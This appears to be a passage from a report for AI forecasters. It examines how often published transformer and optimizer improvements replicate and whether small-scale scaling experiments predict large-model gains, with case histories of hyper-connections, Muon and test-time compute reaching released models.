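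However, the larger runs also suggest that counting only one success is too strict. Seven modifications that had looked at least slightly promising finished training, and all seven beat the unmodified model by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them had been within the noise at the smaller size, and one of those now had the highest score of all. The comparison is weak because Zhao and colleagues trained the unmodified model only once at this size, and one unlucky run could make all seven look good. But if the noise is similar at both sizes, that run's score would have to be more than four standard deviations too low to explain even the smallest gain.

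The ranking of the seven methods at the smaller size did not predict their ranking at the larger one. Softpick fell from first to sixth. A forecaster can use a test like this to decide which methods deserve more attention, but not to predict which will help most.

### When loss and task scores disagree

The forecaster's paper claims its method reaches the same quality with half the computation. If "quality" means training loss, she should also check its task scores. One of the modifications, Sigmoid Attention, lets a transformer weigh each fragment separately instead of dividing a fixed amount of attention among them. Its loss was 2.4 percent higher than the unmodified model's, but its average task score was 16 points lower. SSMax, which adjusts how sharply the model focuses its attention, had a loss 3 percent higher and a task score 6 points lower. A third modification, AttnRes, had almost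 the same task score as SSMax, with a loss 13 percent higher.

In a similar case from Narang and colleagues' table, a model with transparent attention ended with a loss 2 percent higher than the standard model's, but scored 54 on language understanding compared with the standard model's 72. Such cases were exceptions, since ranking all their variants by loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by language understanding, with a correlation of 0.87.

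Sigmoid Attention and SSMax had losses 0.06 and 0.07 higher than the unmodified model. Inventors publish improvements half that size, so anyone comparing losses would have seen that both methods were worse, but not how much worse. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that someone looking only at loss would have placed both methods near the unmodified model. Loss was less useful for finding the gains, because Softpick lowered it by only 0.008, about half the difference between the two runs of the unmodified model on different chips.

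The explanation for the 16-point fall also needs checking. Zhao and colleagues report that Sigmoid Attention's score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dropped from 42 percent to nearly zero, and that it lost 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 benchmarks. Those losses would lower the average by at most 11 points. They also report that SSMax lost roughly 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every task, which does not account for its 6-point fall either.

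### How far to trust the count

Zhao and colleagues chose their 19 modifications to cover the main parts of a transformer, and they say the sample is neither complete nor random. The entries also overlap, since four of them include QK-Norm, alone or in combination. The selection rule required a published test on a model of at least 500 million parameters, but Softpick's inventors report testing it only up to 340 million.

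A result of "no gain" also depends on what the unmodified model already contains. GeGLU, one of the four gated units that succeeded in 2021, was among the seven modifications whose effects were within the noise in 2026, because the baseline was different. Narang and colleagues compared it with an older design in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues compared it with a model that already used SwiGLU, a close relative of GeGLU.

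Neither team adjusted the training settings to suit each method, apart from changing the optimizer for two methods in 2021. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this puts some methods at a disadvantage. LayerScale's inventors, for example, had chosen their settings to go with it. Tuning each method separately would have made the results depend on how hard the testers tried, and the 25 attempts to rescue the Universal Transformer show that tuning may not be enough. But a company that wants a method to work will tune it, and tests with fixed settings only show whether a method works when it is added to a standard model without tuning. The largest models also had only 3 billion parameters, so methods whose gains grow with computation may look worse than they are.

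A failed test can be misleading, as *hyper-connections* show. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running set of numbers that passes through the whole model. In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced this set with several parallel ones and let the model learn how each layer reads from, writes to and mixes them. They reported that one of their models trained 1.8 times faster, close to the speedup claimed in the forecaster's paper.

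In the Tencent test, hyper-connections lowered the average score by 2 points, and training diverged at 3 billion parameters. But Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version with two lanes and without the learned mixing, which their shared code did not support. Most of the benefit comes from that mixing. When Zhu and colleagues stopped the model from learning how to read and mix the lanes, roughly 60 to 80 percent of the improvement in loss disappeared, depending on the version and the test data. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek paper, found that mixing alone accounted for 0.022 of a total improvement of 0.027.

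Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that hyper-connections may help only in much larger models. They write that the inventors tested the method at 671 billion parameters and that DeepSeek-V3 uses it, but both statements are wrong. The largest models in Zhu and colleagues' paper had 7 billion parameters, and the method already improved a model with 1 billion. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with ordinary connections. Xie and colleagues reported a year later that the original method was unstable in a 27-billion-parameter model, and they limited the mixing so that it could not amplify the signal from layer to layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later DeepSeek model that uses this version. A forecaster who treated the Tencent result as conclusive would have dismissed a method that a major developer adopted.

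### Taking a celebrated result apart

A gain can also be real even when the inventors' explanation for it is wrong. To find out what produces a gain, researchers remove or replace one part of a system at a time and measure what changes, which they call *ablation*.

In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which had only 27 million parameters. It reportedly solved 41 percent of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Sapient attributed the score to a design inspired by the brain, in which a slow planning module works with a fast module that handles details. Posts about the paper on X drew more than 4 million views.

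In August, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published its own analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). It first ran HRM on puzzles that are not available online, and the model scored 32 percent. These puzzles may be somewhat harder than the public ones, and ARC Prize would have expected a score of about 10 percent or less if HRM had merely been fitted to the public set. Most of the reported performance was therefore real. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 percent.

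ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time, using the public puzzles.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
| Train only on examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles | 31 percent instead of 41 |
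| Use 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The brain-inspired design contributed little. Even HRM's 5-point lead over the ordinary transformer may partly reflect its greater use of computation. Much of the gain came from repeatedly revising answers, which received little attention in the original paper. Revision mattered most during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds of revision scored over 15 points higher than one trained without it, even when neither could revise its answer in the test.

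The third row of the table matters most for a forecast. HRM trained on the example pairs from the same puzzles it would later face, though not on their answers, and most of its score came from this. It could not attempt a puzzle absent from its training. The 41 percent score was largely genuine, but a forecaster would have been wrong to take it as a sign that small models were about to reason about unfamiliar problems.

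The analysis also implied that if revision was responsible for the gain, a simpler model that kept it should do about as well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which later won ARC Prize's top paper award, uses a single network of about 7 million parameters with repeated revision, and solves about 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1. This supports the analysis. However, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear how much of the newer model's score comes from the network and how much from extra computation during the test.

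### What base rate to start from

A *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate before looking at the details of a new case. They would most like to know how often a published method leads to a capability change, but the two bulk studies measured an earlier step, which is how often a published change to the transformer still helps when another team tries it.

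| Standard of success | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: lower final loss in one run | 15 of 51 | 29% |
| 2021: clearly lower early loss over five runs | 8 of 51 | 16% |
| 2021: the same, without extra parameters | 5 of 51 | 10% |
| 2026: clearly better average score | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| 2026: also passes the correction for 19 tests | 2 of 19 | 11% |
| 2026: also trains stably at 3 billion parameters | 1 of 19 | 5% |

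The share of changes that succeeded depends more on the standard of success than on the year. About three in ten changes showed some sign of a gain, and about one in ten showed a gain that is hard to attribute to luck or extra parameters. These figures are rough. Even if the 19 modifications had been a random sample, 2 successes out of 19 would be compatible with a true rate from 1 to 33 percent.

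A reasonable starting estimate is that a new change to the transformer has a one in ten chance of clearly helping when another team adds it to a standard model of up to a few billion parameters. The chance that it leads to a capability change should be lower, since a gain can pass an independent test and still be worth less than a point. The studies give no base rate for other kinds of advance, such as new training data or chains of thought, which neither tested. They also do not show how many of the failures would succeed after more work, as hyper-connections did.

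The forecaster can do better than a base rate if someone runs the test. Each of the Tencent runs at 1.2 billion parameters took about 16 hours on one machine with eight chips. Three runs with the new method and three without it would take about four days on that machine.

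## What small experiments say about large models

Even if other teams confirm that the new method halves training compute for small models, the saving could be quite different in the far larger models the forecaster is interested in. In the Tencent tests, the ranking of methods changed with model size. Testing a method at several sizes can show whether its advantage grows or shrinks with size, but only if the researchers tune every model well and do not extrapolate too far.

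### Savings that change with size

*Compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance as an old one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this factor as a function of compute, f(C), so the new method needs C/f(C) to match the old method's performance at compute C.

In the simplest case, f(C) is 2 for every C. The new method then replaces a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP with one of 5 × 10¹⁷, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with one of 5 × 10²³. A test at any size gives the right value of f for every other size.

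Now suppose that f(C) is 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP but doubles each time C grows tenfold. At 10²⁴ FLOP it has doubled six times and reached 128, so the new method needs less than 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. A test at 10¹⁸ FLOP cannot distinguish this method from the constant one, and a forecaster who relied on it would underestimate the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor of 64. A test at 10¹⁶ FLOP would be even more misleading, because f(C) is one half there and the method would seem to double the compute needed for training.

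Whether the gain changes with size depends on how quickly each method's loss falls as compute increases. Loss often follows a regular curve called a *scaling law*, such as L = E + A·C⁻ᵃ. Here E is the *irreducible loss*, which remains however much compute developers use, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If the new method follows L = E + B·C⁻ᵇ, setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

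If the exponents *a* and *b* are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is constant. The gain grows with compute if *b* is larger than *a* and shrinks if *b* is smaller. A method is *scale-dependent* if its gain changes with compute.

### Transformers and LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, measured these exponents for transformers and for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading language-model design before 2017. An LSTM reads text one fragment at a time and updates a running summary. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design and size, they adjusted the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

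The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. With these exponents, the formula gives a gain that grows by a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, close to the doubling in the invented example. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as much at a loss 2.5 above it, which takes more compute to reach.

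Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer without four improvements made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so they treat the combined gain from those improvements as roughly constant as compute grows. If the difference is real, the gain would still grow by about a tenth with each tenfold increase in compute, but this is small compared with the LSTM result.

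Researchers measured the effect of individual changes by varying one part at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescale the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Train with the AdamW algorithm instead of a simpler one, SGD | 1.67 |
| Encode word positions with rotations instead of fixed waves | 1.44 |
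| Use SwiGLU units instead of the older GeLU | 1.17 |
| Change how the learning rate falls during training | Less than 1.05 |

If the individual gains multiplied, including the gain from switching from LSTMs, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale. The measured figure was 7.9. For the four improvements missing from the retro transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. Both measured figures come from fitted curves. Individual training runs give 5.9 and 2.7 respectively, still well below the predictions.

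Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts do not fit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes. For the same reason, a forecaster who reads two papers, each claiming that a different method halves training compute, should not assume that using both methods would cut it to a quarter.

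### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute used in notable models in 2023. This is tens of thousands of times the compute of their largest runs. They estimate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352 at that scale.

A better balance between parameters and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended that developers with more compute spend most of it on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's *Chinchilla* study found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. At large scales, following the older advice becomes less efficient as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 from the published formulas and assumed that developers had followed each recommendation in turn, although for many models nobody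 knows what the developers did.

The remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360. That 2.6 includes a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, a figure taken from other papers. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total (log 1,309 divided by log 3,360).

The total depends heavily on the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74. When they kept no measured loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that range exaggerates the uncertainty because the curves no longer match the losses measured in the experiments. The LSTM exponent is the less certain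 of the two, since the team found little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs and says that better settings might narrow the gap.

The earlier *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law with a time trend to existing results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, rather than running new scaling experiments. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this work implies a total gain of 22,000-fold, 6.5 times their own figure of 3,360. The two estimates are closer when expressed as halving times over 11 years, at about 9 months for the larger gain and 11 months for the smaller, and both fall within Ho and colleagues' interval.

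The more important disagreement is about what caused the gains. In their main model, Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms improve at a steady rate over time, by the same factor for large and small models. They also tried models with varying scaling exponents, which fitted the data almost as well, so their data do not settle the question.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post whose author claims no expertise in the subject, gives an example of how a time trend can mislead. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the trend would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years. It would do so even if nobody had improved the transformer and all of the extra gain came from using more compute.

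This affects forecasts that add a trend in algorithms to a trend in compute. If developers stop increasing their compute, some of the expected progress in algorithms may stop too. Measured progress also depends on the comparison model. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the gain of successive mixture-of-experts models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against ordinary transformers. Forecasters should therefore ask how much a new method improves on what developers use now.

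### Can small tests find the big gains?

If the most valuable methods show little benefit in small models, forecasters will get little warning of them from research papers. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes work on this problem by Josephson, Jack Sanderson and others at the University of Chicago's XLab. They divided improvements into two classes. *Compute-independent* improvements help both small and large models. *Compute-dependent* improvements help only when developers use a lot of compute, and may make small models worse.

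Their main example of a compute-dependent improvement is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs for attention. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on small models that had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little, but it became valuable as models grew. In XLab's own test, on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, it gave no gain in training, while three compute-independent improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5.

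Josephson estimates that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain. But the team ran its experiments at only one size and relied on earlier papers to classify each method. He also notes that nearly all the compute-dependent advances they found were the transformer and its derivatives, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often such advances occur.

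Multi-query attention is also a poor example of a gain that small experiments cannot reveal. It is designed to save memory, which comparing training losses would not measure at any model size. Researchers could have calculated in 2019 how much memory a larger model would need, without training one.

Josephson reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson also points out that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most independent researchers can get. He thinks these mid-sized experiments allow companies, but not outsiders, to find compute-dependent methods.

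The LSTM experiments partly support Davidson. The difference in exponents was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and each full set of runs took about 12 hours in a project that used eight older chips. However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew that transformers had outperformed LSTMs, and they had years of published advice on training transformers. Someone testing a new design in its first month would have neither advantage.

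### Gains that shrink

Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) studied *optimizers*, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. AdamW had long been the standard, and many papers claimed that a replacement would train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Several claimed a factor of 2, as the forecaster's paper does.

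The Stanford team compared AdamW with ten alternatives in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3's recipe. The team first checked this baseline and found that changing only the learning rate could make AdamW twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed just because its inventors had tuned it better than AdamW.

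When every optimizer was carefully tuned, none trained models more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of each number separately. Their speed fell to about 1.1 times AdamW's at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, with the longest training runs, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 percent on ten benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98, so the faster training no longer produced better task scores. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

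The amount of training data mattered as well as model size. When Wen and colleagues used more data per parameter for models of up to 520 million parameters, the advantage of the best optimizers grew and Soap overtook Muon. Loss curves also crossed during training, so an optimizer that was ahead halfway through could finish behind.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that the advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow, in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They argue that the larger models in such comparisons had unsuitable *hyperparameters*, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Researchers usually tune these on small models and use a rule to adjust them for larger ones. With rules derived for each optimizer, Muon, Soap and a third method called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW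 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team adjusted Muon's settings with a rule that works for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

This could explain the earlier result. Wen and colleagues also used a fitted rule to choose settings for their largest models, and they checked it with a full search at that size only for AdamW. But the studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so the cause is still uncertain. Large developers have since adopted Muon, which suggests they expect it to help at scale. The dispute is still useful to a forecaster because neither team found a twofold gain over a well-tuned AdamW at any size.

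Qiu and colleagues also explain that tuning matters so much because loss falls very slowly with compute, so a 2 percent change in loss can correspond to a 40 percent change in estimated compute. By the same calculation, a method that halves the compute needed would lower the loss by only about 3.5 percent at a fixed budget. If poor tuning raised the old method's loss by that much in the forecaster's paper, the new method may save no compute.

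### From loss to tasks

A forecaster who accurately predicts a large model's loss may still not know whether the model can do a programming job. Researchers call performance on such tasks *downstream performance*, and it often follows no simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

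The result for a task can also depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found different patterns on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A different set of models and tests could therefore give a share very different from 39 percent.

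The text used to measure loss can also change which training data appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama appeared better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 appeared better when they measured loss on computer code. If researchers change both the training data and the method, the forecaster cannot tell from loss alone whether the method will improve task scores.

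The problem is smaller when all the models train on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models with the same training data and loss tend to have the same capabilities, even if their designs differ. In the paper's own check on several easy tasks, two transformer designs followed the same trend. This helps a forecaster compare methods, but she still does not know what loss a model would need to complete a month-long programming job.

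### Designing an informative test

The same 2026 paper shows how much tuning small models need. The team fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, then checked the predictions on larger models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, they could see one, but its predictions were poor. It became accurate only with 256. Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

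Such searches are practical because small models take little compute to train. If data grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as about 1,000 runs at 34 million. The LSTM experiments used a much smaller search, testing eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short trial runs, which is another reason to treat their exponents as approximate.

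The team then tested its approach on whether a transformer should rescale its numbers before or after each layer's calculation. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". The team trained both designs at 4 million and 34 million parameters, fitted a curve to each design's results, and checked the predictions against models with 134 million parameters. The whole experiment took about as much compute as a handful of runs at 1 billion parameters. Rescaling before the calculation was easier to tune and gave better results over the range they tested.

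Extending the curves further made the answer less clear. Rescaling afterwards appeared to do better eventually if each design had its own irreducible loss, but not if both had the same one. Small experiments give poor estimates of irreducible loss, and the further a curve extends beyond the data, the more the prediction depends on that estimate. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend trusting comparisons near the sizes tested and treating predictions far beyond them with caution.

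An early experiment useful to forecasters would compare the new method with the one developers use now, on the same data and at three or more widely spaced model sizes. The researchers would tune both methods at each size, fit a curve to each method's results at the smaller sizes, and predict the results at the largest size before training those models. They would also report scores on a few tasks that small models can partly do, to check that lower loss still brings better performance.

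Suppose such a test found gains of 2.0 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1.7 at 10¹⁹ and 1.45 at 10²⁰. The gain falls by about 15 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, so if the trend continued it would disappear before 10²³ FLOP. The models she wants to predict may use about 10²⁵. She should not trust the exact point where the gain disappears, especially since the difference between 2.0 and 1.7 is less than 1 percent of the loss and would need repeated runs to confirm. But she would have good reason to leave her date unchanged. If the gains were instead 2.0, 2.4 and 2.9, she should try to get someone to run a larger test soon, because the method could be worth much more than the paper claims.

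## From paper to released model: dated case histories

Even a method that saves compute at every model size makes no difference to users until a developer trains a model with it. Forecasters therefore need to know how long methods take to get from a paper into a released model, and how many do.

### Thirty-six methods that got there

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. Developers had used each one in at least one of two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 (July 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024). The innovations include the transformer, ways of cleaning data, and ways of splitting a training run across thousands of chips.

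Barnett's appendix dates each innovation and marks which of the two models used it. The median lag from that date to the first model marked as using the innovation is 28 months, and half of the lags are between 11 and 57 months. The shortest lag is zero, for methods the developers introduced along with the model. The longest is almost 11 years, for a 2014 method of organising work on a graphics chip.

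These figures overstate the delay because both models had predecessors. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA model, from February 2023, already describes a dozen of the 36 methods. Llama 2 added one more in July 2023, and DeepSeek-V2 used three more in May 2024. Measuring to the first use in either family lowers the median delay to about 18 months and leaves the range unchanged.

Part of the remaining delay is unrelated to the methods. The transformer's lag is 68 months because Meta did not publish a LLaMA model until 2023, although OpenAI had built its first GPT model on a transformer about a year after the 2017 paper. The 2014 chip technique came from work on simulating combustion, so a forecaster interested in language models had no reason to read about it. For recent methods, by contrast, the list is biased toward short lags, because it covers only what two 2024 models contain and so cannot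 include a 2023 method that developers first use in 2027.

Companies put their own methods into released models fastest. DeepSeek invented five of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3, and all five were in that model within a year of publication. Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite their own colleagues' work, so the list may include too many in-house methods.

The list shows that useful evidence often appeared early and in public. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. But Barnett counted only the compute used for experiments in the original papers, and confirming that a method works at scale may have taken much more.

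The inventor of SwiGLU, the gated unit that did well in the 2021 Google tests, published it in February 2020. Narang and colleagues independently confirmed the gain in February 2021, and the first LLaMA used SwiGLU in February 2023. A forecaster who waited for the confirmation would have had two years of lead time instead of three.

The list doesn't measure how often promising papers go unused, because Barnett started with finished models and worked back to the papers. A forecaster starts with papers and doesn't know which ones will matter. If the 36 methods came from 100 comparable papers, someone who believed every paper would have been right about a third of the time, compared with one time in 100 if they came from 3,600. The median lag would be 18 months in both cases. For the forecaster whose paper describes a method that is supposed to halve training compute, the list suggests that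 if a developer ever adopts the method, adoption could well come before her date at the end of 2028, but it doesn't help her estimate whether any developer will.

### Compute at answer time

A model uses compute once in training and again every time it answers. In April 2021 Andy Jones published *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, a study of programs that play the board game Hex and can search ahead before each move. He found that a program with ten times as much training compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search compute to play equally well.

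Six months later, OpenAI researchers found a similar trade-off in language models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had one model write 100 solutions to each problem and a second model choose the one it rated most likely to be correct. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

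In July 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI, which writes for forecasters, reviewed several such techniques in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. They found the largest compute savings on tasks where answers are easy to check, such as programming problems. That same month Noam Brown, known for building poker programs that search ahead, announced he was joining OpenAI to look for a general version of the methods that had worked in games.

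*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, published by Snell, Lee and colleagues in August 2024, compared a small model that used extra compute for each answer with a model 14 times larger. The small model could outperform the larger one on problems it already solved some of the time, but extra compute helped little on the hardest problems. On 12 September OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that marked a clear change in capability. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam in one attempt each, compared with 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o.

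o1 was released 41 months after Jones's paper, 14 months after Epoch's review and five weeks after Snell and colleagues' paper. The last of these came too late to have prompted o1, which must have been in development for much longer, but an outsider could have learned from it what was coming.

The early evidence was right about the exchange but was less informative about how developers would make it. OpenAI trained o1 to reason in writing, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The theorems about intermediate steps partly explain why this helps. A forecaster might instead have expected language models to search through possible sentences, as Jones's programs searched through possible moves. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, its researchers reported that they had tried a tree search like those used in games but had not managed to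 make it work at scale.

The timing was also hard to predict. A forecaster who read Jones in April 2021 and predicted a large gain in language models within two years would have had to record a false early warning in April 2023, even though her reasoning was sound. A four-year forecast would have come true with seven months to spare.

### Hyper-connections

The history of hyper-connections is less straightforward. The first evidence was good, but the method then failed at a larger size. After developers had already solved that problem, an independent test gave a misleading impression.

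Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance introduced the method in September 2024 and reported that it made training faster. Their best-known model, with 7 billion parameters, also scored 6 points higher than the unmodified model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They saw no sudden jumps in loss in any run with the default version of the method, and described it as more stable than ordinary connections.

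That stability did not hold at 27 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the loss surged at around step 12,000 of training. They traced the problem to the mixing of the parallel lanes. Each layer multiplies the lanes by a small table of learned weights, and these effects compound across layers, so the combined mixing could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times. Even 14 percent growth at each of 60 mixing steps would make a signal about 2,600 times as large.

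DeepSeek's constrained version, mHC, requires every weight in the table to be zero or positive and every row and column to sum to 1. Suppose two lanes carry the values 10 and 2, and each lane's new value is three quarters of its own old value plus a quarter of the other's. The new values are 8 and 4. They are closer together, but their total is still 12, and it stays at 12 however many layers repeat the mixing.

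Outsiders could check this design before DeepSeek released a model with it. In January 2026, Yang and Gao pointed out in *mHC-lite* that DeepSeek's procedure satisfies the constraint only approximately, and that small errors can build up over many layers. Their version builds the table as a weighted average of ways to reorder the lanes, which satisfies the constraint exactly. They reported that it matched or outperformed mHC. They had an incentive to favour their own variant, but their work was also early evidence from another team that the general approach worked.

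DeepSeek released a preview of *DeepSeek-V4* in April 2026, 19 months after the ByteDance paper and four months after the constrained version. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each fragment of text. The Tencent test in which hyper-connections lowered scores appeared in May. A forecaster who waited for that test would have been misled about a question that a released model had already settled.

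A more complete test by a different team supports the original claim that the method helps. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active, and averaged the models' scores on five benchmarks.

| Connections between layers | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.678 | 52.4 |
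| Hyper-connections, original design | 1.660 | 55.8 |
| mHC | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned reading and writing, no mixing | 1.660 | 55.4 |

All three modified versions beat the ordinary model by about 3 points. The differences among them are one point or less, which may be noise on so few benchmarks.

The last row was surprising because DeepSeek, in its own ablation, had attributed most of the benefit to mixing. But DeepSeek added mixing first and learned reading and writing afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found that either part alone does about as well as mHC, so whichever part researchers add first will seem to provide most of the benefit. This may also help explain the Tencent result. Zhao and colleagues changed only the output side of each layer, so their model may have lacked a complete version of either part. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tencent has since used the version without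 mixing in a preview of its Hy4 model.

It is much less clear that hyper-connections changed what AI can do. The table shows a drop in loss of about 1.1 percent. By a rough conversion based on Qiu and colleagues' work on optimizers, that is worth 20 to 25 percent more training compute, well short of the 1.8-fold speedup in the original paper. The method also slows training, because chips spend longer moving the extra lanes in and out of memory. DeepSeek reported a slowdown of 6.7 percent for mHC, while Zhang and colleagues measured 7 to 27 percent. At the upper end, the slowdown could cancel the compute saving. Scores rose by 3 points, more than the drop in loss would suggest, but no one outside DeepSeek can tell how much of DeepSeek-V4's performance comes from its hyper-connections, since the company also changed the optimizer and the attention layers. By DeepSeek's own estimate, the model's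 reasoning was 3 to 6 months behind the leading models.

### Muon

Keller Jordan and several collaborators introduced the optimizer Muon in October 2024 through a public competition. Contestants tried to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as fast as possible on one machine with eight chips. Muon cut the record time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Anyone who could rent such a machine could repeat the run in less than half an hour, which made the claim far easier to check than most. But the evidence was very small in scale, and gains from new optimizers have often disappeared.

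The Chinese company Moonshot AI adopted Muon within months. In February 2025 its researchers published *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, which describes two changes that Muon needed for larger runs: shrinking the parameters slightly at every step and adjusting the size of the updates to the shape of each matrix. The paper reports that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. The researchers also released Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model trained with Muon. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. At that size some attention scores grew too large during training, so the company added a procedure to limit them.

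Moonlight was released four months after the competition record, Kimi K2 nine months after it, and DeepSeek-V4 18 months after it. DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for most of its parameters and AdamW for a few parts, including the first and last layers. Its designers prevented the growth in attention scores by normalizing the numbers used to compute them, so they didn't need Moonshot's procedure.

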